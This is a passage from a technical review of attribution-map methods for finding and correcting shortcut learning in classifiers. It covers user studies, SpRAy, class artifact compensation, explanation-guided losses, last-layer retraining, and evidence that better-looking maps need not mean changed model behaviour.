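The 2022 study tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the faulty versions, one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers compared maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag:

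| Comparison | Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, with the tag's true location | Hands | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, with the tag's true location | Hands | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| | Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
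| Faulty and normal models' maps of the same untagged image | Hands | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Dogs | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

On tagged images, the maps matched the tag's location fairly well for both the faulty and the normal models, even though the normal models did not use the tag. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, which is another reason to insist on testing the model with edited images.

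The untagged images represent an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and never sees an example of it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such an engineer no reliable warning. The figures alone don't prove this, because by the paper's guide, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean two maps look only weakly alike. But the engineer would have no normal model to compare with, and two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, so the conclusion is reasonable for someone looking at one model's maps.

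The set-up is also pessimistic in one respect, because a shortcut in the training data usually appears in some of the test data too, as the watermark did, and a search through the whole dataset would include those examples. Seeing them would not help much with the blurred background, which the maps failed to reveal reliably even when the researchers knew it was there.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which scores named concepts, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a decision. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings:

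| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw no explanation rated it 4. The maps made people hesitate but not reject the model. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad rating. It helped only with TCAV, perhaps because TCAV scores the suspected cue by name, while viewers of a map must decide for themselves whether a bright patch matters.

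*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a more optimistic view, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. The comparison addresses whether an explanation contains the information needed to detect a shortcut, but the user studies suggest that people may still fail to act on that information.

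### How reliable is SpRAy?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult conditions, training classifiers on five image tasks that each had a cue strongly linked to the label. For four of the tasks, they used only 1,000 images for training and validation, with 10 images for each of the rarest combinations of cue and label. The fifth task used a real set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which larger follicles tended to be more mature.

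Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. In one version of the simplest task, judging the brightness of a small square, the classifier scored 97.5% on validation images but only 51.1% on a test set in which the cue no longer predicted the label.

SpRAy's job was to sort the images according to the cue. The table shows what share of the images that SpRAy placed in the rarest groups really belonged there:

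| Task | Cue | Correct in the rarest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 82% to 100% |
| Maturity of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 63% and 76% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colours typical of one hospital | 73% and 82%, with one group not found |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 20% and 58% in one version, no usable groups in the other |
| Blond hair | Sex of the person | No usable groups |

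The poor result for the watermark is surprising, since SpRAy's original success was finding a watermark. But in this test every photograph had one, and only its opacity varied. The rarest groups also had very few examples.

Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of them by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also had to try many settings, including which layer of the network to compute the scores for. They knew what the cue was, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups. The clarity of the maps was not a reliable guide to the quality of the groups, since even some poor-looking maps worked well.

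Some of SpRAy's failures in this study would be useful to an engineer looking for unknown faults. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and it grouped portraits by background colour instead of sex. Delzer and Bender suspect that both features happened to correlate with the labels in their small samples. SpRAy was bad at sorting images by the cue they had chosen, but it may have found shortcuts they did not know about.

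Sorting errors matter more if the engineer uses the groups to correct the model. On the follicle images, average accuracy across the groups was 72.5% without correction. One correction method raised it to 79.8% when it used the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used SpRAy's groups. The most consistently successful method did not need group labels, although Bender had helped to develop it.

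### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that research on attribution seldom shows anyone using it to debug a model in practice. Much of the evidence in this section supports him. In the planted-fault studies, the researchers already knew what the fault was, and the people who did not know made little use of the maps.

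The work on PASCAL VOC is the best counter-evidence, because nobody had planted the watermark or the blue strips and the dataset was a popular benchmark. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of comparing the two classifiers' scores class by class. The scores differed most for birds, dogs and sheep. The comparison did not flag horses, because the Fisher vector classifier did well on them by using the watermark. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* later applied an extended version of SpRAy to ImageNet, to a benchmark of faces and to photographs of skin lesions. It reports unwanted cues in these widely used datasets and ways to reduce the models' reliance on them.

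These cases show that attribution maps can reveal real faults that ordinary testing misses, but not how often this happens, because the people searching were experts in their own method and papers rarely report searches that found nothing. A better test would give faulty and normal models to engineers who didn't develop the method, and compare how many faults they found with and without maps. A team can run a small version of this test before relying on its own search. One person plants a cue in a copy of the training data and trains a model on that copy, and a colleague who doesn't know the cue tries to find it.

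## Correcting a model that relies on the wrong evidence

Once an edit has confirmed that a model relies on a shortcut, the choice of correction depends mostly on what the engineer can obtain.

| Correction | What it requires | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data | A way to delete the cue or add it to other classes | The cue stops predicting the label, so relying on it no longer reduces the training error |
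| Penalise the map | Rationales for some of the training examples | It can work even if the cue and the object always appear together |
| Remove the cue from the activations | Examples with and without the cue | The model needs no retraining |
| Retrain only the last layer | A small dataset in which the cue does not predict the label | It takes minutes |

The simplest change to the data is to delete every example that contains the cue and train again. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that this also discards useful evidence, and that retraining a large model from scratch may cost too much. Adding a cue to an image is usually easier than removing one, since an opaque watermark, for instance, has destroyed the pixels underneath. To correct the model that relied on Birchfield's white square, an engineer could paste the square onto half the cat images and half the automobile images,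 then continue training. This is the correction to try first when a cue is easy to paste, because it works whether or not any map is faithful.

### The explanation loss

Explanation-guided training often adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss measures errors in predicting the labels. The explanation loss, weighted by λ, measures how far the model's attribution map differs from a rationale.

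A model with two inputs shows how the extra term can help. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the evidence from an object and x₂ is the evidence from a watermark. The correct output is 2x₁, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image.

| w₁ | w₂ | Output when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Output when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

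All three models fit the training data perfectly, because the task loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, which is 2 in each. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training ends with both equal to 1, since they receive identical updates. Adding λw₂² to the loss makes (2, 0) the only minimum for any λ > 0, because lowering the watermark's weight w₂ and raising w₁ by the same amount leaves the task loss unchanged.

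Real cues are rarely interchangeable with the object. Suppose that the correct output equals x₂, so the watermark predicts it perfectly, while x₁ has a correlation of only 0.8 with it. If both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the task loss is the mean squared error, the best weight on the watermark is

w₂ = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ)

This is 0.5 when λ = 0.36 and 0.09 when λ = 3.6, and it never reaches zero. Giving up the watermark completely would raise the task loss from 0 to 0.36. A corrected model may therefore do worse on data that still contain the cue, so an engineer who picks λ by ordinary validation accuracy will tend to pick too small a value.

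### From gradient penalties to bounding boxes

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient of the model's output f on irrelevant inputs:

Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ)²

mᵢ is 1 for inputs an expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the others. In the two-input model, with only the watermark marked, the expression equals w₂². Ross and colleagues report that their models generalised much better when conditions changed between training and testing. They also ran a version without annotations, which produced several classifiers with different decision boundaries.

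Training has to calculate how the explanation loss changes with each weight, so the attribution map must be differentiable and quick to compute. Plain gradients meet both conditions, but they miss a cue whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids that problem, but *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) reports that training with it can take up to 30 times as long. The paper proposes expected gradients, which uses random training examples as baselines and can sample just one point between a baseline and the input at each training step. Sampling one point adds only one gradient calculation per step.

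Erion and colleagues also tried penalties that need no rationales, such as one that favours similar scores for neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this penalty more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but reduced it from 93% to 85% on clean ones. It is poorly suited to correcting a known shortcut, because neighbouring pixels in a watermark can also have similar scores.

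*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four explanation losses on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. For rationales, it used bounding boxes, which take much less work to draw than exact outlines.

| Loss | What it favours | Effect of using a box |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | A large share of the positive scores inside the box | The model can rely on any part of the box |
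| L1 | Even, high scores inside the box and none outside | Background in the corners of the box should score highly too |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | High scores inside the box | Nothing discourages high scores outside it |
| RRR*, a general form of the 2017 penalty | Low scores outside the box | Nothing encourages high scores inside it |

If a map has positive scores of 3 and 1 inside the box and 1 outside it, the share inside is 0.8. The energy loss gave the best balance between this share and classification performance, while L1 gave the best overlap with the box. With boxes on 25 training images (1% of PASCAL VOC's), the share inside rose by up to 23 percentage points and the F1 score fell by only 0.3 points. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected results with the energy loss but made those with L1 noticeably worse. Rao and colleagues also applied the penalty at an intermediate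 layer, which improved the pixel-level maps by about as much as penalising them directly and made training 1.7 times as fast.

These results measure plausibility, meaning agreement with the boxes. A more informative test used Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. Rao and colleagues used boxes for 1% of the training images and measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst, in this case waterbirds on land.

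| Training | Worst group | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy | 56.1% | 71.2% |

In a reversed version of the task, the model had to name the background, and the penalty favoured attribution scores outside the box. The energy loss again helped, raising worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%. The penalty therefore changed the models' decisions as well as their maps, and could steer them towards either kind of evidence. But random guessing would score 50% on the worst group, so the 56.1% on the original task suggests that most of the reliance on the background remained.

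On ordinary test photographs, the models usually lost some accuracy as their maps improved. Rao and colleagues explain that the background is still useful when test images resemble the training images.

### Penalising the gradient around each example

The 2017 penalty uses the gradient only at the training example. Suppose a model's output is the earlier function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the strength of a watermark. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 and so is the penalty, although removing the watermark would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

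Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the largest gradient that occurs when the irrelevant inputs change by less than ε:

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here ξ is the change, and multiplying by m confines it to the irrelevant inputs. In the watermark example, an ε above 1 is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function, where the gradient is 1, so the penalty takes effect.

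Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried random changes, a gradient-guided search, and a guaranteed upper bound calculated by tracking the possible range of every value in the network. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three datasets have planted cues, and ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, some with bandages.

| Training | Digits | Skin images | Film reviews | ISIC | Plants |
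|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| 2017 penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| 2017 penalty plus a limit on output changes | 88.1% | 70.1% | Not reported | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Random changes | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Guided search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Upper bound | 94.7% | 78.1% | Not reported | 71.5% | 82.3% |

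The upper bound did best on three of the four datasets for which its results were reported. No version was best on every dataset, and on ISIC the guided search did worse than an existing method. Some results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for random changes on the plant images. There is a good case for checking gradients around each example, but it is still unclear which approximation to use.

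### Vision transformers and vision-language models

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) applies an explanation loss to vision transformers and generates the rationales automatically. A language model lists features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model marks them in the photographs. Fine-tuning then raises the AttnLRP scores inside the marked areas and lowers those outside. Another loss term rewards confidence in the class the model already predicts, to protect the model's accuracy.

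The fine-tuning set had only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The tests included five collections of unusual or altered images. One was ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. Average accuracy on it across three vision transformers and a convolutional network rose by 7.3 percentage points for the 500 fine-tuning classes and by 8.0 points for other classes. On sketches the gains were only 2.4 and 0.8 points, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs they were below 0.4 points. The gain on the other classes is good evidence that the models did not just memorise which parts to highlight in the classes they were fine-tuned on.

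Elisha and colleagues also removed each term of the loss in turn. Fine-tuning the transformer ViT-B with the full loss raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 24.1%. Accuracy reached only 19.1% without the term that lowers scores outside the marked areas, and 18.0% without the confidence term. Removing the term that raises scores inside the marked areas made no difference on this test, but did on some others.

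They conclude that marking meaningful parts works better than marking whole objects, but the evidence for this is weak. On ImageNet-A, they report 26.1% for parts and 24.1% for whole objects. The full method also scored 24.1% in the result given in the previous paragraph, with the same model and test set, so its score varies by as much as the supposed advantage of marking parts.

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the map as part of the reward for training vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The model writes eight answers to each question. An answer gets 1 point if it is correct, 1 point if it follows the required format, and up to 1 more point, equal to the share of its map inside a human-drawn box. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If two correct, well-formatted answers have shares of 0.5 and 0.2, they earn 2.5 and 2.2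 points, so training favours the first. Unlike an explanation loss, this reward does not require a differentiable map.

Gong and colleagues trained on 8,080 questions with boxes. The average share inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to 30.1%. Because the reward directly favours a larger share, accuracy is better evidence of a real improvement. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was a modest 1.5 points higher than with similar training without the map reward. The reward can do little for a model that already uses the right region but misinterprets it, a problem Morais and colleagues found when audio-language models processed sounds.

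### The cost and quality of rationales

Rationales can take a lot of work to produce. For *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (2019), Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues had 43 people edit 30,917 attention maps by hand, about 700 each. Their network multiplies its internal features by its own map, so editing the map can change the answer even without retraining. Editing the maps corrected the answers for 168 of 1,000 misclassified photographs.

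Fine-tuning on the edited maps brought smaller benefits. The error rate on the 100 hardest ImageNet categories fell from 31.16% to 30.88%. On ten of these categories, a smaller network's error rate fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. If the test used ImageNet's usual 50 validation photographs per category, the smaller network classified only 11 more photographs correctly.

Later methods need far fewer rationales, as the 25 boxes on PASCAL VOC show. Ghitu and colleagues report that their penalty is effective with rationales for 20% of the training examples, and that the quality of the rationales matters more than their number.

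Automatic rationales save labour but can make the model worse. Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, compared several kinds on eight sets of photographs. One kind came from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. Another simply used the brightness of each pixel. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent:

| Photographs | No rationale | SAM | Brightness | Learned masks |
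|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 |
| Location 46 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 |
| Location 100 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 |

SAM's masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets. They also did worse than brightness on six, although brightness has nothing to do with which object matters. Hong and colleagues say that both kinds improved performance over training without rationales, but SAM's accuracy figures mostly show the opposite.

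The learned masks come from a second network trained alongside the classifier. It learns to mark regions that keep the classifier confident when they are present and lower its confidence when they are removed. The learned masks beat training without rationales on six of the eight sets, but they are a poor choice for correcting a shortcut. If the classifier relies on a watermark, keeping the watermark preserves its confidence, so the second network would learn to mark the watermark as good evidence. Even if software draws the masks, someone who knows the task still has to decide what counts as evidence.

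### Class artifact compensation

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* proposes two corrections, together called class artifact compensation, that do not penalise the map. It avoids such penalties partly because a map can change while the predictions stay the same (see the next section). Both corrections start with images from one class, some with the cue and some without, which can come from the groups that SpRAy finds.

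The version called A-ClArC fine-tunes the model:

1. **Describe the cue.** For a watermark, extract its pixels and transparency. For a cue that varies in shape or position, choose a layer and train a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets of images by their activations there. The classifier's weights give a direction, v, that represents the cue.
2. **Add the cue to every class.** Paste the watermark onto a random share of the training images, or shift their activations along v towards the average for images with the cue.
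3. **Continue training.** If the cue is in the activations, freeze the chosen layer and those before it, so that v keeps its meaning.

The version called P-ClArC leaves the model's weights alone. After the chosen layer, it inserts a step that moves each set of activations x to the average position of clean images along v:

h(x) = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

Here v has length 1 and z is the mean activation of the clean images. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and an image has activations (5, 6). Its position along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. If the clean images average 2.8 along v, the step subtracts 5v and leaves (2, 2). The step doesn't change anything at right angles to v, but it removes both the cue and any useful evidence the network encodes along v.

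In a test of A-ClArC on handwritten digits, 20% of the training images of one digit had a distinctive colour. When every test image had that colour, the accuracy of some models fell to about 10%. After correction with A-ClArC, all the models came close to their normal accuracy of about 99%.

Results on ImageNet were more mixed. Pasting cues into the training images clearly helped with Chinese characters on cartons and with a jigsaw pattern, but hardly helped with a watermark on garbage trucks. Adding cues to the activations worked better in the paper's tests. Correcting at the input worked best for simple patterns, and at a later layer for mannequin heads, which vary in position and appearance.

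However, the activation tests used the same direction v to add the cue to the test images. Passing these tests shows that the model has become insensitive to v, but v may not represent the cue correctly. Judging by the maps, v seemed to misrepresent one such cue, a coloured pattern on photographs of ocarinas.

A direction can also capture more than the intended feature. In the class "stole", every photograph with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. Applying P-ClArC at a later layer to remove the corners mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, and the relevance of the corners rose. P-ClArC is still a good way to try out a correction, because the engineer can remove the extra step afterwards.

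### Retraining the last layer

Sometimes a network has learned to detect both the object and the cue, and only its last layer gives the cue too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a correction for this called deep feature reweighting. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes its two stages. The engineer trains the whole network as usual, then freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer to a small, balanced dataset. For the bird task, this dataset could contain equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.

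In the two-input example, a single balanced case is enough to determine both weights. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the correct output is 2, then w₁ must be 2. Since the weights must add up to 2 to fit the other images, w₂ must be 0.

Kirichenko and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on popular shortcut benchmarks from retraining a model's last layer. On large ImageNet models, this significantly reduced reliance on background and texture after only minutes on one graphics processor. When balanced data are available, any method that requires rationales should therefore have to outperform last-layer retraining. Sometimes balanced data are missing, as in the Waterbirds-100 training set, which has no waterbirds on land, so the engineer would have to find or create such images. Sorting existing images into groups automatically is risky. Delzer and Bender found that one correction method lowered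 accuracy when it used groups produced by SpRAy.

The last layer is also limited to the information that reaches it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network sometimes discards important attributes before that point. They instead fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. An engineer can check for this problem by fitting a last layer to plenty of balanced data and testing it on new balanced images. If it still does badly, the network has probably lost the evidence in earlier layers, and the correction has to include them.

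## Checking that the correction changed the model and not only its map

After explanation-guided training, a better-looking map is weak evidence that the model has changed, because the training optimised the map directly. The model may still rely on the old cue, so the engineer has to check its behaviour separately.

### How a model can meet the penalty and keep the cue

As the last section explained, a gradient penalty can miss a cue whose effect has levelled off. It can even make the model rely on the cue more. Suppose part of a model responds to a watermark through a sigmoid unit, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The table compares a gentle version of this unit with a steep one, where s is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if it is absent:

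| Unit | Output with watermark | Output without | Gradient at s = 1 | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(4(s − 0.5)) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| sigmoid(20(s − 0.5)) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.0000008 |

If training starts from the gentler unit, making the unit slightly steeper lowers the penalty. Training can keep making it steeper until the penalty almost vanishes, while also making the output depend more on the watermark. Removing the watermark would then move the output from almost 1 to almost 0, although the gradient at s = 1 is only about 0.0009.

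In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show a similar effect in a small trained network. Their data had two coordinates, and the network was supposed to ignore the vertical one. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran vertically past every training point, so moving a point slightly up or down did not change the answer. Between the points the boundary curved, so larger vertical moves could still change it. The boundary straightened only when they also forced the whole model to be very smooth, which can reduce its accuracy.

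They recommend changing the irrelevant inputs during training and requiring the same label, which penalises the model's errors instead of its gradients. This has a weakness when the cue covers many pixels. In their example, D irrelevant inputs each equal the correct answer exactly, and one relevant input equals it plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input, a linear model gives the relevant input a weight of

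K / (K + D)

With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input but 0.10 for 90 of them, because the model can average out the added noise. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining these changes with a gradient penalty.

### Guided attention in a text classifier

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using rationales that marked the important words. They used one map method at a time in the explanation loss, then compared the rationales with maps from several methods, including ones the loss had not used. Two of these, ALTI and DecompX, trace how information from each word mixes through the layers.

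The map scores below are the percentage chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random map would score 50. The last column is the average F1 score on four other collections of reviews. "Added" means training minimised the sum of the two losses, as usual. "Enforced" means training minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a strict limit.

| Map method used in training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on other reviews |
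|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention, added | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Attention, enforced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, added | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Rollout, enforced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| Gradient times input, enforced | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

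When the loss used top-layer attention, the attention map's agreement with the rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement rose by only 5.5 points for ALTI and barely changed for the other maps. Someone who checked only the attention map would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

Ferreira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing local map methods, which use a single layer, from global ones, which trace the calculation through the whole network. Suppose a classifier relies on the director's name, but the rationale marks the word "dull". A lower layer can copy information about the name into the vector at "dull". If the top layer then puts all its attention on "dull", the explanation loss is zero even though the classifier's answer still depends on the name. Their layer-by-layer results fit this account, because guiding attention improved agreement only at the top layer.

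A global method makes this harder, because the loss covers the route the name's information took. But adding a global loss alone had almost no effect, as the row for rollout shows. Training kept the classification loss low and left the explanation loss far above the level it could have reached. Enforcing the limit did change every map, but it also reduced accuracy. With gradient times input, the F1 score on one set of long film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8.

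The small gain from guided attention is also hard to attribute to better reasons. Ferreira and colleagues found that it came largely from fewer training runs that generalised badly, and they saw no link between how well a model matched the rationales and how well it performed on other reviews. The losses under enforcement are harder to interpret because a heuristic produced the training rationales, so the limit may have pushed the model away from useful words that the heuristic missed. The study also covers only one pretrained model and one task. Its evidence that a model can satisfy a local penalty without changing its other maps is much stronger than its evidence that relying on the right words does harm.

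### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Comparing maps gives only indirect evidence of what a model uses. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured it directly with images that they had assembled from separate parts. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10, and the task is to name the item. There were 20,000 training images in each version of the dataset, and three kinds of shortcut:

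- a coloured square in the top-left corner
- a background whose subject, such as ships, goes with one type of clothing
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. With ten classes, a random shortcut would match in 10%. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using four objectives from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), separately and together. They used the exact outline of the clothing as the rationale.

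| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Copies of the images with everything except the clothing replaced by a plain fill |
| Uncertainty | Copies with the clothing covered, for which the model should give every class the same probability |
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution scores outside the clothing |
| Alignment | A reward for similarity between the map and the outline |

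They measured the model's accuracy on new images with a random shortcut. They also subtracted its accuracy on the shortcut alone from its accuracy on the clothing alone, so a negative result means the model does better with only the shortcut. Using six map methods, they measured plausibility as the share of the map's scores inside the outline, and faithfulness with a form of deletion test.

Training on the clothing alone improved the model's behaviour most, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The penalties on the map raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. Dembinsky and colleagues reported each objective at the penalty strength that scored best on the images with random shortcuts, so the true gains are probably a little smaller.

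Replacing everything around the clothing removes the square and most of the background, and accuracy improved most when these shortcuts were strong. Replacement can't remove a tint from the clothing itself, so the gains were weaker on tinted images. The map penalties compared more favorably with replacement on these images, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

One of the behavioural measures slightly overstates how well the winning method works. The test images with clothing alone use the same plain fill as the extra training images, so a model trained on those extra images may do better partly because it has already seen that fill in training. The accuracy gain with random shortcuts doesn't have this problem, because the images used to measure it have ordinary backgrounds.

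As in the text study, the improvement in the maps depended on how closely the test method resembled the one in the loss. The loss used plain gradients, and plausibility rose similarly for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but less reliably for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that using a different map method in the loss might have changed the balance.

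They interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before training, overlap between a map and the clothing may give some evidence of what the model uses. Once training rewards that overlap, it can rise for reasons unrelated to the model's decision.

Faithfulness scores also can't show on their own whether the model changed. When the square matched the class in 95% of training images, training with all four objectives raised accuracy on images with random squares. The convolutional network also did better on the clothing alone and worse on the square alone, and its maps shifted towards the clothing. Yet the maps became less faithful on the deletion test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps changed more than the model's behaviour, so they understated how much it still relied on the square. The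 original maps had scored well because they correctly highlighted the square.

### Gains from irrelevant rationales

An improvement on shifted test data is better evidence than an improved map, but it doesn't prove that the rationales caused the improvement. The best-known cautionary example comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Models can often do well on this task while ignoring the image. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", guessing "tennis" will usually work. The benchmark VQA-CPv2 gives the training and test sets different mixes of answers so that such guesses fail.

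Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this benchmark by 8 to 10 points by training the model to be more sensitive to image regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with bad relevance scores in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. Some were the human scores reversed, so that the least relevant regions counted most. Others were random, and in one version they changed on every pass through the data.

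| Rationales | Test accuracy with HINT | Test accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between real and bad rationales were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss worked by disrupting what the model had learned about common answers. With HINT and real rationales, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. Test accuracy also fell, from 64.4% to 61.3%, on a related dataset whose answer mix stays the same between training and test. They then tried a loss that needs no rationales and pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to 1% of the training examples, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

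The human rationales improved the maps somewhat. The region that most influenced the model was among the three most relevant regions for about 30% of HINT's correct answers, a higher share than with the bad rationales. Accuracy was the same, so the better maps don't seem to have contributed to it.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

In medical imaging, a model's accuracy can improve without its maps improving, and its maps can improve without its accuracy improving. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built two X-ray tasks with misleading training data. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one source of X-rays. In the other, 90% of the training patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken from one direction, either front to back or back to front. The test data reversed the pattern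 in both tasks.

The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the gradient map's highlights and the rationale, divided by the total area the two cover together.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
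| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
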